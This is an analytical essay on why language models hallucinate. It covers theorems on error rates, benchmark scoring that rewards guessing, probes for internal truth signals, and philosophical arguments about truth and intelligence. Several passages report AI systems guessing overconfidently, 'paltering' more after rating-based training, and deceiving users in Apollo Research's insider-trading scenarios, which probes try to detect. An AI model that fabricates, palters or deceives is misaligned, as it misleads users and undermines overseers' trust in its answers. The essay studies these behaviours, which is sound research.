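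The bound is close to the true error rate for a single unknown birthday, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model that has never read about the person can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the quiz wrong. Since δ is zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The true error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

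A model that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong, which is consistent with the theorem. If people who write about birthdays nearly always give a date, such a model is very badly calibrated, so δ is close to 1 and the bound is too weak to imply any errors. But the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make δ small. If the model gave the accepted statements too little probability overall, raising all their probabilities together would improve its fit to the training text. The theorem therefore applies to models straight after this stage. It does not show that a finished product has to hallucinate, and Kalai and colleagues write that a well-trained assistant *should* be poorly calibrated in this sense.

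### Facts that appear once

A second theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The hallucination rate of such a model on these facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

The proof uses an idea of Alan Turing's for estimating how much one has not yet seen, and it doesn't rely on the model forgetting what it has read only once. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, when many birthdays appear only once in the training data, it is a sign that many others are missing from it. A model that imitates text will still supply a date for the people whose birthdays are missing, and the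 date will almost always be wrong.

The bound includes three small corrections. For birthdays, one is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. Another shrinks as the data grow, and the last is δ again. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated method reaches roughly the same rate, so the bound can't be much higher.

Simulations support the prediction. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. They also deliberately miscalibrated a model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, which fits the role of δ in the theorem.

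Rare facts are only one source of error. Models seldom get a country's capital wrong, because capitals come up often. But they have often invented references to books and articles, which also tend to come up more than once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model's design can also make some questions hard. LLMs process text in chunks rather than letters, so they have been poor at counting letters. An earlier version of their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK.

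### Why guessing pays

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how people score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model that cannot determine someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses a date, and no chance if it declines to answer. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

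Two small OpenAI models were compared on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, the test Hendrycks and colleagues use to measure hallucination. The models received the questions first in the normal way, and then with a note that wrong answers would not be penalized.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, normal question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, normal question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
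| o4-mini, told that errors are free | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that errors are free | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy on normal questions, although it makes nearly four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. The bottom row shows that when errors carried no penalty, the share of questions GPT-5-mini declined fell by about 62 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 points. The additional answers were therefore right roughly 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the answers it originally gave. This is good evidence that the model could tell, to a useful extent, which questions it couldn't answer correctly.

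The remedy they propose is to state the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering with a probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only if p is more than L/(1 + L). A well-calibrated system should therefore decline more often as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of the time on SimpleQA in February 2026:

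| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 75% | below 0 | below 0 | below 0 | below 0 |
| 9 | 90% | below 0 | below 0 | below 0 | below 0 |

Declining every question would have scored zero, which is better than all four models did at the two higher penalties. A score below zero at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers were right, although the models were told to answer only when they had more than a 90% chance of being right. With one exception, the models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores at the higher penalties.

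The test may exaggerate the overconfidence a little. SimpleQA's questions were chosen because GPT-4 had tended to get them wrong, and a set of trick questions makes even a well-calibrated person look overconfident. A model might also accurately estimate its chances of being right but fail to apply the rule.

The claim about incentives is harder to establish than the theorems. Kalai and colleagues show that popular tests reward guessing, but not that this is why models guess. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and their explanation puts much of the blame on test designers, although developers can train their models with any scoring rule. OpenAI itself released GPT-5-mini, which declines most of these questions, so developers can resist the incentive. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of their proposal. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a test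 that always specifies this is less like ordinary use.

### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. Its *net score* adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and ignores refusals, on a scale from −100 to 100. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67, with 79% of its answers right. The improvement is larger than it looks, because in October 2026 the company removed the questions that had become too easy.

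The company's *hallucination rate* is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined to answer or answered partially. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which is very small by current standards, is next at 8%.

A model with very little knowledge can therefore have a low rate. The first row of this table shows Fable, whose accuracy and net score imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong. The second row shows an invented model that rarely gives a definite answer.

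| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% | 67 |
| Invented cautious model | 20% | 3% | 77% | 4% | 17 |

When Fable can't answer a question correctly, it makes up an answer more than half the time. Most people would still rather consult Fable than the cautious model, but a user who can't tell which answers are made up might prefer the cautious model for a question about drug doses.

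The same figures allow a rough comparison with the models that Kalai and colleagues tested. With 79% right and 12% wrong, Fable would score 43 out of 100 at a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, but −29 at a penalty of 9. The questions are different, and nobody told Fable about any penalty, so it had no reason to be as cautious as a penalty of 9 requires. About 87% of the answers it gave were right, which would be enough for only some purposes.

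### Does anything inside a model track truth?

A model that states a falsehood may still contain information that the statement is false. Researchers look for this information with a *probe*, a simple classifier. They record the activity inside a network as it processes thousands of statements, then train the probe to sort the recordings into true and false. If the probe also works on new statements, some pattern in the network's activity correlates with truth.

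The first results were encouraging. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that their probes classified statements as true or false with 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model. Collin Burns and colleagues had already found a method that didn't need labels. It searched for a signal that took opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and found that they failed in basic ways. For example, probes that had learned from plain statements did badly when the statements contained "not". This could happen if a probe had learned only that "Paris" and "France" belong together, since it would then accept both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". They also objected in principle to the method without labels. Negating a sentence flips its truth,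 but it usually also flips whether most people would agree with it, so the search might find popular opinion instead.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark provided better evidence later in 2023, in *The Geometry of Truth*. When they altered a model's internal activity along the direction their probe had found, the model treated false statements as true. This intervention shows that the model uses the signal, whereas a successful probe shows only a correlation.

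More recent work suggests there is no single truth signal. Hadas Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), trained probes to detect when a model's answer was wrong. The probes worked well on the kind of question they were trained on but often failed on other kinds. Sometimes the model's internal activity pointed to the right answer even though the model kept giving a wrong one. These cases fit the idea that some hallucinations don't come from gaps in knowledge.

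Detecting lies is a slightly different task, because a liar contradicts the information they have. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Apollo Research, 2025) tested a probe on Llama 3.3 70B in situations where the model deceived people, such as by hiding insider trading. The probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies when set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers still considered it too weak to rely on as a defence. Such a probe might also be responding to the intention to deceive, in which case it would miss an honest mistake.

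### What someone believes and what is so

Doctors, teachers and lawyers often need to keep track of other people's beliefs that they know to be false. Suzgun and colleagues tested whether LLMs can do this with questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. According to Nature Asia, models from GPT-4o onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. The models tended to correct the user instead.

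When the belief was somebody else's ("Mary believes that X"), the newer models were only 1.6% less accurate on false beliefs than on true ones, compared with 15.5% for the older models. The newer models therefore seem able to separate belief from fact, but something about the first person interferes. People might also get the first-person questions wrong, since speakers don't normally ask whether they believe what they have just said they believe, and a listener could reasonably assume they were asking whether it is true.

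Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found strong support for that explanation. They gave ten open models the same statements in 18 phrasings. Accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones with "I believe", and 50 points lower with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", the gap reversed, and accuracy was 14 points lower for true claims. One would expect this reversal from a model that checks the claim, finds it true, and answers that the user does not doubt it.

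Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction that either required the models to check the facts or forbade them to. The table gives the models' accuracy on false claims, where the right answer is still always yes.

| Phrase | No instruction | Must check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| I believe / think / suppose / am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| I am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
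| I vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| I seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Adding a one-sentence instruction removes more than half of the errors in the first two rows, so most of those errors come from answering the wrong question. An inability to represent the user's belief would be harder to fix. But some errors remain with the instruction. The ten models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about Claude or GPT-6.

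The researchers also measured attention inside the ten models, meaning how much one part of the text influences the processing of another. In nine of them, attention to the false claim was significantly higher when the model went on to answer wrongly. The researchers then reduced this attention while the models were answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at acknowledging false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging whether the same claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%, so the two abilities are partly separable in that model. The change had little or no clear effect in the other nine models.

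### Checking a claim

Checking matters most when a system never learned the answer, because checking can supply the missing information. The easiest check is to repeat the question, which requires no outside source. In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Someone who knew the date would have given the same answer each time, so disagreement is a warning sign.

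The 2026 paper turned this into a procedure in which a model answers a question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. Judging by the scores on ordinary SimpleQA questions, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%. Its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, because it sometimes gave a right answer once and a wrong one the other time. The procedure can't catch an error the model makes consistently, such as repeating a popular myth.

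Mathematical proofs can be checked far more strictly, because a proof checker such as Lean rejects any faulty step, however plausible. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 325 of the manuscripts (45%) came with code for a proof checker, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. Human readers have to check the rest. Mathematicians who advise the company called the publication "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

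Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three in less than 24 hours because of a sign error, meaning a plus where there should have been a minus or the reverse. They made up about 0.4% of the manuscripts, but others may also contain errors. The episode shows how different the ability to solve problems is from the ability to recognize errors. The model solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve, yet it presented a faulty argument in the same form as its sound ones. Lean would reject a sign error of that kind because the next step would not follow.

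People still have to check that the statement in the code matches the one in the paper, but that is much less work than reading the whole proof. Few other subjects have anything like Lean. Checking a birthday requires a record of it, and checking a medical claim may require a trial. Developers often use a second LLM as the judge instead, which is quick and works on any subject but doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Kalai and colleagues note that even in mathematics, such judges sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct.

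## Must a general intelligence be able to tell truth from falsehood?

Tests can measure how well a system tells truth from falsehood, but they can't show whether a system that couldn't do it at all might still be generally intelligent. The answer depends partly on how strict the requirement is. The strictest would be never to be wrong. Weaker ones are to do better than chance, to find and correct one's own mistakes, and to know when one can't tell.

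One way to measure whether a system does better than chance is to subtract the percentage of false statements it accepts from the percentage of true ones it accepts. A system that accepts every statement scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0 on average. The newer models in the study by Suzgun and colleagues scored 82.6 out of 100.

### Catching one's own mistakes

Chomsky and colleagues make truth central to intelligence but don't require infallibility. Human explanations are often wrong, and they regard this as part of thinking: "To be right, it must be possible to be wrong." They do require criticism, which means proposing explanations and rejecting those that fail. They argue that LLMs can't do this, because an LLM can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round, and only adjusts probabilities over time. In their view, LLMs either produce truths and falsehoods alike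 or give only noncommittal answers.

The requirement is more convincing than the charge that LLMs fail it. People have also learned that the earth is flat, and anyone who wants to refute the theory has to understand it. Giving the flat-earth and round-earth theories the same standing would be a defect, but a score of 82.6 shows that LLMs generally don't. They may manage this by remembering what reliable texts say, though, and criticism also has to work on claims that nobody has assessed yet. Their record on such claims is mixed. Coding agents correct their own programs after seeing them fail, but OpenAI's mathematical model missed the sign error that led the company to withdraw three manuscripts.

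### The coin in the pocket

Chomsky and colleagues mostly assert that intelligence needs criticism. In *Rational Animals* (1982), the philosopher Donald Davidson tries to prove the deeper claim that a creature can't believe anything unless it understands that beliefs can be wrong.

Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, and you are surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson thinks that to be surprised, you must not only change your belief but also notice the contrast between the old belief and the new one, and so come to believe that the old one was false. This belief about a belief requires the idea of a world that is the way it is whatever you think. According to Davidson, every belief depends on a large stock of other beliefs, and nobody could have such a stock without being open to surprises of this kind.

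Sorting things correctly is not enough by this standard. A creature may distinguish colours and tastes, learn from experience, and respond to new things as it did to similar old ones without grasping the difference between what it takes to be so and what is so. Likewise, a simple classifier that sorted statements into true and false with few errors would score high on the measure above but would not have the idea of truth.

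Davidson also holds that only creatures with language have this idea. In his example, a dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks at the oak. Most people would say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. But the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and it makes little sense to ask whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree. Davidson argues that having a belief about trees requires many other beliefs about them, such as that they grow and can burn. Talk of the dog's beliefs may only be a convenient way to predict its behaviour. Someone who knew nothing about engineering might likewise predict a heat-seeking missile's path by supposing that it wanted to destroy a plane.

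The step from truth to language is the weakest part of the argument. Notes from the Wired's *Rational Animals by Donald Davidson* (2025) points out that Davidson admits he has no direct argument that language is the only way to get the idea of objective truth. *Davidson's Master Argument* adds evidence against that claim. In a 1992 experiment, five-month-old infants watched someone put two toys behind a screen, one after the other. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys react similarly when their expectations are broken. If surprise shows that a creature has the idea of being mistaken, then infants have that idea more than a year before they can talk.

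Davidson could reply that the infants were startled, not surprised. Their longer looks show that they detected a mismatch, but not that they judged an earlier belief to be false. Couto (2022) defends a more modest reading, on which Davidson meant to show only that we could never confirm that animals think, not that they don't.

For a definition of general intelligence, the question of language matters less than two conditions that apply even if language isn't required. A thinker must grasp that it could be wrong, and much of what it believes must be true. If someone told us that trees have feathers, live in the sea and lay eggs, we would conclude that they were thinking of something else, not that they had false beliefs about trees. So if general intelligence requires beliefs, it requires accuracy well above chance.

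Whether LLMs have beliefs is a further question. Davidson explains the missile's movements by the beliefs of the people who built it, and one could similarly attribute an LLM's apparent beliefs to the people who wrote its training text. But he also denies that the missile has beliefs on the grounds that it lacks a thinking creature's rich range of behaviour, and that is much harder to say of an LLM.

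### Talk without concern for truth

Another argument concerns what speakers are trying to do. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit, his term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as saying that a bullshitter may do neither, but necessarily misrepresents what he is trying to do. An estate agent who calls every flat "sought-after", for example, will sometimes be right by accident.

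The Language Log post takes its title from a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, who apply Frankfurt's idea to LLMs. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a system is trying to perceive the world and failing. In their view, ChatGPT only produces text that looks like a normal reply, with the same indifference to truth whether its statements are true or false. They call this "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also involves an intention to mislead people about what one is doing, and they are less sure that ChatGPT can do that.

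*The Polite Liar* (2025) traces the indifference to a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they like. The paper argues that these ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone rather than truth. That is an exaggeration, because a rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will mark down an answer that says Sydney. Raters favour true answers when they can recognise them, and otherwise favour whatever sounds plausible.

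*Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces a numerical index of indifference to truth and reports that training on human ratings is associated with more indifference. The training particularly increased "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. A seller palters if he says that a car passed its inspection but leaves out that the engine has since failed.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. This is mainly a dispute about the word "bullshit", since soft bullshit doesn't require any intention. A more serious problem is that Hicks and his co-authors infer what a system can do from how developers made it. Students who care only about their marks still learn a lot of chemistry if the exam is good. Similarly, training that rewards convincing text could produce a system that can tell truth from falsehood, because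 knowing the truth often makes it easier to be convincing.

Natural selection also favored traits that led to more surviving offspring, rather than truth for its own sake. If such a process could never produce an ability to track truth, humans would lack that ability. Some researchers accept something close to this conclusion about human perception.

### When does usefulness require truth?

The psychologist Donald Hoffman compares perception to the icons on a computer screen. A file's icon doesn't resemble the file, and it is useful because it hides the details. Likewise, he argues, evolution gave us perceptions that guide useful action and not perceptions that show us the world as it is. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) quotes his group's finding that "veridical perceptions can be driven to extinction" by perceptions tuned to utility. (Veridical means accurate.)

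Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues later proved a theorem that they called "Fitness Beats Truth". As *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) describes it, two kinds of animal compete in a mathematical model. One uses its senses only to get the highest payoff. The other first works out the most likely state of the world. The one that goes straight for the payoff always drives the other to extinction.

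An invented example shows how this can happen. An animal chooses between two pools, each equally likely to have a salt level of 1, 2, 3 or 4. Levels 2 and 3 are worth 10 points, and levels 1 and 4 are worth nothing. The animal can see only two colours. If its eyes are tuned to truth, it sees the lower two levels as red and the upper two as green. Each colour then covers one good level and one bad one, so the animal can only guess, and it averages 5 points. If its eyes are tuned to payoff, it sees levels 2 and 3 as green and the others as red. It then picks a green pool whenever there is one, which happens three times in four, so it averages 7.5 points.

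Now suppose the animal's needs change from day to day. When it needs a lot of salt, only levels 3 and 4 are worth 10 points, and when it needs little, only levels 1 and 2 are.

| What the animal needs | Payoff eyes | Truth eyes |
|---|---|---|
| A moderate amount of salt | 7.5 | 5 |
| A lot of salt | 5 | 7.5 |
| Little salt | 5 | 7.5 |
| **Average** | **5.8** | **6.7** |

Eyes that show an animal payoffs rather than the truth beat accurate eyes when the animal has one fixed need, but lose to them when it has each of three needs equally often. Berke and colleagues (2022), cited in *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026), used evolutionary simulations to argue more generally that an animal with flexible goals and fixed perception must perceive accurately. Most definitions of general intelligence require the ability to pursue many different goals, so the conditions in which perceiving payoffs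 beats perceiving the truth are those of a specialist.

Two papers raise other objections to the theorem. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* argues that judging where things are requires accurate models, so for this task "fitness needs truth". *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the basic result circular, because it amounts to saying that evolution favours whatever improves fitness. The paper adds that the theorem does not explain how an animal could find the features that matter for its fitness.

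However, false beliefs can be useful. In the simulations in *Evolving useful delusions* (2014), agents that misperceived their own payoffs, and acted rationally on what they perceived, came to cooperate with each other. The shared misperception sustained their cooperation, because an agent that began to see its payoffs accurately could have exploited its neighbours for a short-term gain.

The practical case for requiring a general intelligence to tell truth from falsehood is that people who act on false beliefs usually fail. When they succeed, the belief tends to work only for a narrow range of purposes. People once blamed malaria on bad air from marshes, so they drained marshes, and malaria became rarer because there were fewer mosquitoes. But the belief gave them no reason to worry about a clear garden pond, where mosquitoes also breed.

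Even if Hoffman is right about perception, intelligence can correct it. We can't see the ultraviolet patterns that bees see on flowers, but we know about them because people built instruments that detect them.

### Fair play for the machine

The best-known objection to demanding truth from machines, and one of the oldest, comes from Alan Turing's *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, given to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947.

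Turing was answering an argument from logic. Logicians had proved that, for certain formal systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. The argument claimed that a mathematician would search for new methods and eventually reach a decision. Turing replied that the machine could also be allowed to try, even if it sometimes gave wrong answers, since mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques. We give the mathematician another chance, and Turing asked for the same "fair play" for the machine. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

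The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* connects this with Turing's 1946 remark that a machine might show intelligence at chess if it were allowed to risk "occasional serious mistakes". The entry notes that the dispute continues. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks human error is irrelevant, because the mind can see the truth of statements that a formal system can't prove.

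Turing's remark refutes the demand for infallibility, but it gives no reason to tolerate a machine that can't tell truth from falsehood at all. His lecture includes a design for catching errors. He wanted programs to frequently test equations that must hold if everything is in order. If a test failed, the machine was to stop and display which one.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about the link between intelligence and error. It defines consistent reasoning as answering a question correctly however it is worded. It proves that for some basic problems in arithmetic, any program that attempts consistent reasoning and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, although a narrower program could get all the same problems right.

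In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second. The quickest plan is to use only the faster treatment, for two seconds. If the two rates were equal, any split of the time between them would be equally quick.

The difficulty comes from the many ways to describe a number. Instead of writing "1/2", one can give a program that calculates the number to any desired accuracy. To find out which of two such numbers is larger, a machine can calculate both more and more accurately until a difference appears. If they are equal, a difference never appears, but the calculation never rules out one appearing at the next step.

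Only one problem in the set used by the proof, the tie, has more than one correct solution. If each problem comes in a single fixed wording, a specialised program can store an answer to the tie and calculate the rest, so it is never wrong. But if the problems can come in any wording, no program can recognise every wording of the tie. Bastounis and colleagues can write questions that a given AI cannot answer correctly. Roughly, such a question describes the two rates using a program that contains a copy of the AI. This program keeps the rates equal until the copy has chosen a treatment, then makes the other treatment very slightly faster.

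The result is less alarming than it sounds. Mistakes can happen infinitely often and still be rare, just as there are infinitely many square numbers but only 1,000 of the first million numbers are squares. The mistakes may also be trivial, since in this example the wrong treatment might take a trillionth of a second longer than the right one. The trick question also has to be about as long as the AI's own code for arithmetic. If nobody can separate that code from the rest of a modern LLM, the question would be billions of characters long.

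Bastounis and colleagues answer that a general intelligence can't refuse questions for being too long. A person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of a string of any length. But this only requires looking at the end of the string, so it doesn't show that people could cope with the trick question.

They also prove that no checking program can have, for every answer to such questions, a probability above one half of judging it correctly. If one did, somebody could rewrite it as a checker that is always right, which is impossible. The proof only rules out a guarantee for each individual question. A system could still be right about 95% of the questions that people actually ask, and could know that this is its average.

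A program can escape the paradox by saying "I don't know". It can calculate for a fixed time, answer with a proof if it has found a difference, and otherwise give up. Such a program is never wrong, and with enough time it solves every problem except the tie. Hansen (2026), one of the paradox's discoverers, says that no modern chatbot has a mechanism for determining when it can be certain, and that AI can't surpass human intelligence without one. In mathematics, an LLM that reports only proofs that Lean accepts comes close to having this mechanism, although it relies on a separate program to check the proofs.

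This theorem about inevitable error therefore supports requiring a general intelligence to know when to abstain. However, it shows only that a system needs this ability to be *trustworthy*, which Bastounis and colleagues define as never answering incorrectly. We call people intelligent even though they don't meet that standard either.

### Russell's turkey

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Xu (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of learning, using a story known as Russell's turkey. A farmer feeds a turkey at the same time every day, and the turkey concludes that he always will, but one day he kills it.

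Xu distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In false memorisation, a model contradicts something in its training data, which developers can in principle correct. In false generalisation, a model extends a pattern to a new case where it doesn't hold. Xu argues that false generalisation is inevitable in an open world, where tasks are unlimited and the future need not resemble the past. He relies partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem from machine learning, which implies that no learning method is better than any other without assumptions about future cases.

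A system could avoid these errors by refusing every question whose answer it hasn't stored, but then it would be a database. If someone tells a system that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, it should be able to work out 1 × 2. Xu doesn't expect a second model that detects errors to solve the problem either, because the detector also has to generalise to new cases.

These arguments correctly rule out perfection, but they imply very little about how many mistakes a system has to make. If the farmer feeds the turkey on 300 mornings and kills it on the next, the turkey's prediction that it will be fed is right 300 times out of 301. An imperfect detector helps too. If a system gets 10% of its answers wrong and the detector catches four errors in five, people see wrong answers to only 2% of their questions. Xu himself reports a proof by Suzuki and colleagues that good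 enough data and methods can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. He objects that the proof assumes that future questions resemble past ones, but he also accepts that the world isn't completely unstable, since nobody could adapt to a world that was.

One of Xu's examples of false generalisation is the belief that the earth is the centre of the universe. Astronomers reasonably drew this conclusion from limited observations and later gave it up. The error doesn't count against their intelligence, though being unable to correct it would.

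### Do machines make a different kind of mistake?

Chen and colleagues excuse hallucination on the grounds that people have false memories too. Many people, for instance, remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s, although he became president of South Africa in 1994. Several readers at Daily Nous thought the comparison failed.

Elisa Freschi objected that an LLM errs by picking the wrong statistical association, not by misremembering or misperceiving, which is why its mistakes can be completely unlike ours. This may be true, but it shows only that LLMs work differently from us. Block's Martians, whose psychology is nothing like ours, would presumably make strange mistakes too, and that would be a poor reason to call them unintelligent. Strange mistakes make a system harder to rely on, though, because people can't guess where it will go wrong.

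Another reader, nikolasdi, made a better objection. A philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends, and her errors would probably match what she says. He thinks an LLM's errors are "completely unpredictable". The weakness is real, but he overstates it. GPT-5-mini was right far more often on questions it answered even when wrong answers were penalized than on those it answered only when they carried no penalty. So it could partly identify the limits of its knowledge, though a good professor would do this better.

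People don't always know their limits either. In Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, patients often fill gaps in their memory with invented memories that they believe. David Duffy, also commenting at Daily Nous, compares LLMs to people with such conditions and doesn't think the conditions deprive anyone of general intelligence. If he is right, a system can be generally intelligent even if, on some subjects, it can't tell when it doesn't know something.

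Young children suggest another limit on what a definition can require. In a typical false-belief test, a child watches a boy put chocolate in a cupboard and leave, then sees someone move it to a drawer. When asked where the boy will look for the chocolate, most children under about four choose the drawer. According to *Davidson's Master Argument*, children talk about their own and other people's thoughts well before they can pass such tests. Anyone who counts a talkative three-year-old as generally intelligent therefore can't require the ability to recognise other people's false beliefs, though many definitions use adults as the standard.

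None of these people would score 0 on the measure of true statements accepted minus false ones. A patient who invents a trip to Paris still knows that ice is cold and that the door is shut. Someone who scored 0 would be as ready to believe that a hot stove was cold as that it was hot. It is hard to see how such a person could plan or learn from mistakes. A minimal ability to tell truth from falsehood is therefore plausibly necessary for general intelligence, though no theorem establishes this. The case for any higher threshold is much weaker, because people differ so much in how often they are right and in how well they know their limits.

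### What a good liar has to know

A student who guesses at random on a 20-question true-or-false test will get about ten right, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 wrong. If a student does get them all wrong, the most likely explanation is that she knew every answer and chose the opposite. She would then be as able to tell truth from falsehood as a student with full marks, and would differ from him only in how she used that ability.

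An AI system that reliably deceives people must also be able to tell true from false on the subjects it lies about. A system that regularly palters needs this ability too, because its statements must be true as well as misleading. So the increase in paltering that *Machine Bullshit* reports is hard to explain by a simple lack of knowledge. A definition based on capacities should require the ability to tell truth from falsehood but not honesty, even though honesty matters for safety.

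Indifference is harder to classify than lying, because a speaker who doesn't care about the truth can sound like one who can't recognise it. One way to distinguish them is to give the speaker a reason to care. An estate agent who describes every flat as dry will check carefully for damp before buying one for himself. If he still couldn't tell a damp flat from a dry one, he would lack the ability to recognise the truth, not just concern for it.

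For an LLM, the equivalent is to change the penalty for a wrong answer. Once GPT-5-mini was given a note saying that errors carried no penalty, it declined hardly any questions. The note can't have removed any of the model's knowledge, so the model's willingness to guess was largely a disposition. But the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested still guessed too much under heavy penalties. Those models either couldn't judge their chances of being right well enough or didn't act on that judgment, and the scores alone don't show which.

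## Is tool use part of intelligence or an aid to it?

A system that doesn't know an answer can often look it up, calculate it or ask somebody. Researchers disagree about whether such help counts towards its intelligence. Psychologists and biologists faced a similar question about animals, because many people believed that only humans used tools and treated tool use in an animal as a sign of a mind like ours.

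### Sticks, pebbles and bent wire

During the First World War, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler tested chimpanzees at a research station on Tenerife by putting fruit out of reach and leaving sticks and boxes nearby. Several chimpanzees stacked boxes under a hanging banana and climbed up. In the best-known experiment, a male called Sultan had two hollow sticks, each too short to reach a banana outside his cage. He failed for more than an hour, even after Köhler put a finger into the end of one stick as a hint. Later, while playing with the sticks, Sultan happened to hold them end to end. He pushed the thinner one into the thicker one, ran to the bars and pulled in the fruit.

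Köhler thought the chimpanzees had insight into their problems, but experience mattered too. In 1945, Herbert Birch gave six young chimpanzees food they could reach only with a stick. Most failed at first, but all succeeded after three days of playing with sticks.

The standard definition of animal tool use comes from the biologist Benjamin Beck, who published it in 1980 and revised it with Robert Shumaker and Kristina Walkup in 2011. Roughly, an animal uses a tool when it handles an object outside its own body to change another object, another animal or itself more efficiently, and is itself responsible for positioning the tool properly. By this definition, a sea otter that cracks a clam with a stone is using a tool, but a gull that drops a clam onto rocks isn't, because it never handles the rocks.

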